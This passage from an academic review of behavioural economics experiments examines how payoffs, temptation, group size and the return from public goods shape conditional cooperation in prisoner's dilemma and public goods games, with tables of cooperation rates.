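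Mutual cooperation paid each player 500 points in all eight games. The games differed in how much a second mover gained by defecting on a cooperator, how much the first mover lost as a result, and whether mutual defection paid 200 or 400. Averaged over the games, 38% of the 106 people who finished cooperated conditionally, 45% always defected, 12% always cooperated, and 5% did the opposite of the first mover. The average reaction was 38 − 5, or 33 percentage points, because people who always make the same choice add nothing to it and those who do the opposite reduce it.

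Only 26% of people used the same strategy in all eight games, half of them always defecting and half always cooperating conditionally. The switching by the other 74% is not strong evidence that payoffs change reactions, because people also change strategies when the payoffs stay the same. When Muller and colleagues repeated one public goods game five times, only 37% never changed. At the same rate of change per repetition, about 18% would never change in eight games. The two experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the switching had nothing to do with payoffs.

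The differences between games are better evidence, because random switching should largely cancel out in the averages. They can be compared with the predictions of a well-known model by Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike earning more than others. Let T be the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, S the payoff left to that cooperator and R the payoff from mutual cooperation. By returning cooperation, a second mover gives up T − R but avoids being ahead by T − S. If each point of being ahead feels as bad as losing β points, the second mover returns cooperation when

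β > (T − R) / (T − S).

The higher this threshold, the fewer people should cooperate conditionally. The table puts the eight games in order of the threshold:

| Second mover's gain from defecting | First mover's loss | Payoff from mutual defection | Threshold for β | Conditional cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 480 | 200 | 0.17 | 42.5% |
| 100 | 460 | 400 | 0.18 | 48.1% |
| 100 | 410 | 200 | 0.20 | 35.8% |
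| 100 | 320 | 400 | 0.24 | 44.3% |
| 300 | 480 | 200 | 0.38 | 38.7% |
| 300 | 460 | 400 | 0.39 | 34.9% |
| 300 | 410 | 200 | 0.42 | 33.0% |
| 300 | 320 | 400 | 0.48 | 27.4% |

The shares mostly fall as the threshold rises. The main exception is the third game, where fewer people cooperated conditionally than the model predicts. In a regression on all the choices, conditional cooperation fell by about 2.5 points when the second mover's gain rose by 10% of the mutual-cooperation payoff, and rose by about 2.7 points when the first mover's loss rose by the same amount.

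The effect of the gain could arise if players were selfish but sometimes made mistakes, since they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes lose them more. This wouldn't explain the effect of the first mover's loss, which doesn't change the second mover's earnings. That effect is the best evidence here that concern for the other player changes the reaction, though it is significant only in the regression, not when the games are compared in pairs. Players answered eight questions about the payoffs before each game, which may have made them focus on payoffs more than people usually do.

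Other experiments with a second mover also found that payoffs affect conditional cooperation. Gächter and colleagues cite one by Clark and Sefton in which doubling the payoff from defecting on a cooperator significantly reduced conditional cooperation, although mutual cooperation no longer gave the players the highest total in that game. At Northwestern, Reuben and Suetens found more reciprocity in the last round when mutual cooperation paid more, but they had few participants.

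### Temptation and group size in repeated games

Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, varied both the temptation to defect and the number of players in a repeated game with δ = 0.75. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) later published a final version under the same title. Each player chose to cooperate or defect, then saw only whether the round was a success, meaning that all the others had cooperated, or a failure. A cooperator earned $20 after a success, and a defector earned $11 after a failure. Cooperating lost a player either $9 or $1, whatever the others did. The table shows how often people cooperated in the last five of 20 matches:

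| Players | Loss from cooperating | First round | Cooperated, success | Cooperated, failure | Defected, success | Defected, failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $9 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 4 | $9 | 0.04 | – | 0.00 | – | 0.01 |
| 4 | $1 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 10 | $1 | 0.36 | – | 0.74 | – | 0.03 |

(The last four columns show cooperation after each combination of the player's own choice and the result of the previous round. A dash means that the combination never occurred.)

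Players cooperated at almost the same rate after a success, or after a round in which they had defected and the others had failed to cooperate, wherever this could be measured. Their responses varied when they had cooperated and someone else hadn't. Vespa and colleagues conclude that players were significantly more forgiving when cooperating lost them $1 than when it lost them $9. The obvious explanation is that they risked less money by trying again.

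The extreme figures are weak evidence of how people typically react. In groups of four with a $9 loss, people made only about ten cooperative opening choices in those five matches, so the rate of zero is based on very few decisions. In groups of ten, nobody saw a success, so anyone still cooperating had probably done so through many failures, and the 74% may describe a few persistent people rather than a typical response. A failure also means something different in a larger group, because one defector among nine others is enough to cause it.

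The reaction is the difference between cooperation rates after success and after failure, so it can be measured in only two of the treatments. Among players who had just cooperated, it was 66 percentage points in pairs with a $9 loss and 47 points in groups of four with a $1 loss. This 19-point gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly 21 points.

Vespa and colleagues designed these two treatments to make cooperation equally risky. In both, Grim is worth choosing over Always Defect if each other player has at least a one-third chance of using Grim. After the first round, cooperation was similar, at 45% in pairs and 41% in groups of four. But the groups of four cooperated much more in the first round (79% against 50%) and were more forgiving after a failure. They lost more of their early cooperation because one defector among four spoils the round for everyone else.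 So two incentives can produce similar levels of cooperation from different starting points and possibly different reactions.

Some groups of four could also exchange messages before each match. With the $9 loss, messages raised first-round cooperation from 4% to 99%. After cooperating in a failed round, players in these groups cooperated again about 30% of the time, close to the 32% in pairs who couldn't communicate. Messages may not have changed how players reacted to a failed round, but too few players cooperated in groups of four without messages to tell.

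First-round cooperation could also change quickly when the incentive changed. In sessions that switched from groups of four to pairs after ten matches, it jumped immediately from 18% to 60%. In sessions that switched from pairs to groups of four, it rose from 53% to 60% in the first match after the switch, then fell to 17% by the end of the session. Data from that first match alone would have suggested that larger groups did not reduce cooperation.

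### The return from a public good

In public goods games, the obvious incentive to vary is the marginal per capita return, m. A player who withholds a token gains 1 − m, and each groupmate loses m. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the gain from 0.7 to 0.5 and increases each groupmate's loss from 0.3 to 0.5. If people respond as they did in the sequential games, both changes should increase conditional cooperation.

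Thöni and Volk's comparison of 17 experiments doesn't fit this prediction. Gächter and colleagues report that the share of conditional cooperators was similar across them, although the return and group size varied. This supports Burton-Chellew and West's assumption that the mix of types doesn't depend on the return. But the experiments also differed in their participants and procedures, which could hide a moderate effect. The slope could also change while the share stays constant, because the share doesn't measure how strongly conditional cooperators respond.

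Estimating the slope at different returns would help to decide between matching and learning from earnings. At a return of 0.4, Fischbacher and Gächter's results are equally compatible with a player who responds to others' contributions with a slope of 0.32 and one who responds to earnings with a slope of 0.27. The two rules stop being equivalent when the return changes. In a group of four, earnings are

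20 − (1 − m)x + 3m·y,

so each extra token in the others' average contribution adds 0.9 to earnings at a return of 0.3 and 1.5 at a return of 0.5. If the response to earnings stays the same, the other-lag coefficient should be about 0.24 at the lower return and 0.40 at the higher one. If players match others' contributions in the same way whatever the return, it should be 0.32 at both.

We can't settle this by comparing existing experiments. In Neugebauer and colleagues' groups of three with a return of 0.5, raising the others' average contribution by one token raised a player's earnings by 1, compared with 1.2 in Fischbacher and Gächter's game. The earnings rule therefore predicts a slope of 0.27 instead of 0.32. The estimated slope was about 0.19, but it came from 18 people in fixed groups, while Fischbacher and Gächter changed the groups every round.

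Changing the size of the stakes would provide another test. If every payoff doubles, g and l stay the same, so a selfish, risk-neutral player who plans ahead has no reason to react differently. Someone who follows the Bush–Mosteller rule with a fixed aspiration level would react differently, because outcomes that used to disappoint could become satisfactory. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the raw size of payoffs had no significant effect on first-round cooperation, but that result doesn't cover how players react to earlier rounds.

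### How far the findings agree

Backhaus and Breitmoser found that incentives changed the shares of types, while Gächter and colleagues found that incentives changed people's strategies. These findings can both describe the same change. When someone who used to return cooperation starts to defect whatever the first mover does, that person's reaction has changed, and the population has one fewer conditional cooperator. If types were fixed traits, changing the payoffs could not change their shares among people drawn from the same population. The stable response probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma therefore describe the strategies people choose between, not what each person would do under every incentive.

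The incentive to return cooperation also differs between the two kinds of game. In the one-shot sequential game, returning cooperation always reduces the second mover's earnings, and a larger temptation increases that loss. In a repeated game, a player who has just reached cc can expect a cooperative partner to continue, so cooperating again may earn more than defecting over a wide range of payoffs. A higher temptation then matters mostly in the first round, when players don't know whom they are facing.

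The findings on how players react after they cooperated and their partner defected (cd) are harder to reconcile. Vespa and colleagues found that players forgave more when they lost less by cooperating, while Backhaus and Breitmoser found almost no relationship between payoffs and cooperation after mixed outcomes. One possible reason is that Backhaus and Breitmoser's threshold combines g, l and δ in a single number. A player who cooperates again after cd risks losing l again, so l may matter separately. A game with a large l and a high δ can be as far above the threshold as one with a small l and a low δ, even though a player who forgives a defector risks losing much more in the first game.

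The range of payoffs may matter too. On the common scale, the $1 loss makes g and l both 0.11, whereas l was 0.57 even in the most favorable of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 games. People may forgive a defection much more readily only when doing so costs them almost nothing. To test this, researchers could vary l while keeping g and δ fixed, and have the computer occasionally reverse a partner's choice so that cooperative players in every treatment experience some defections.
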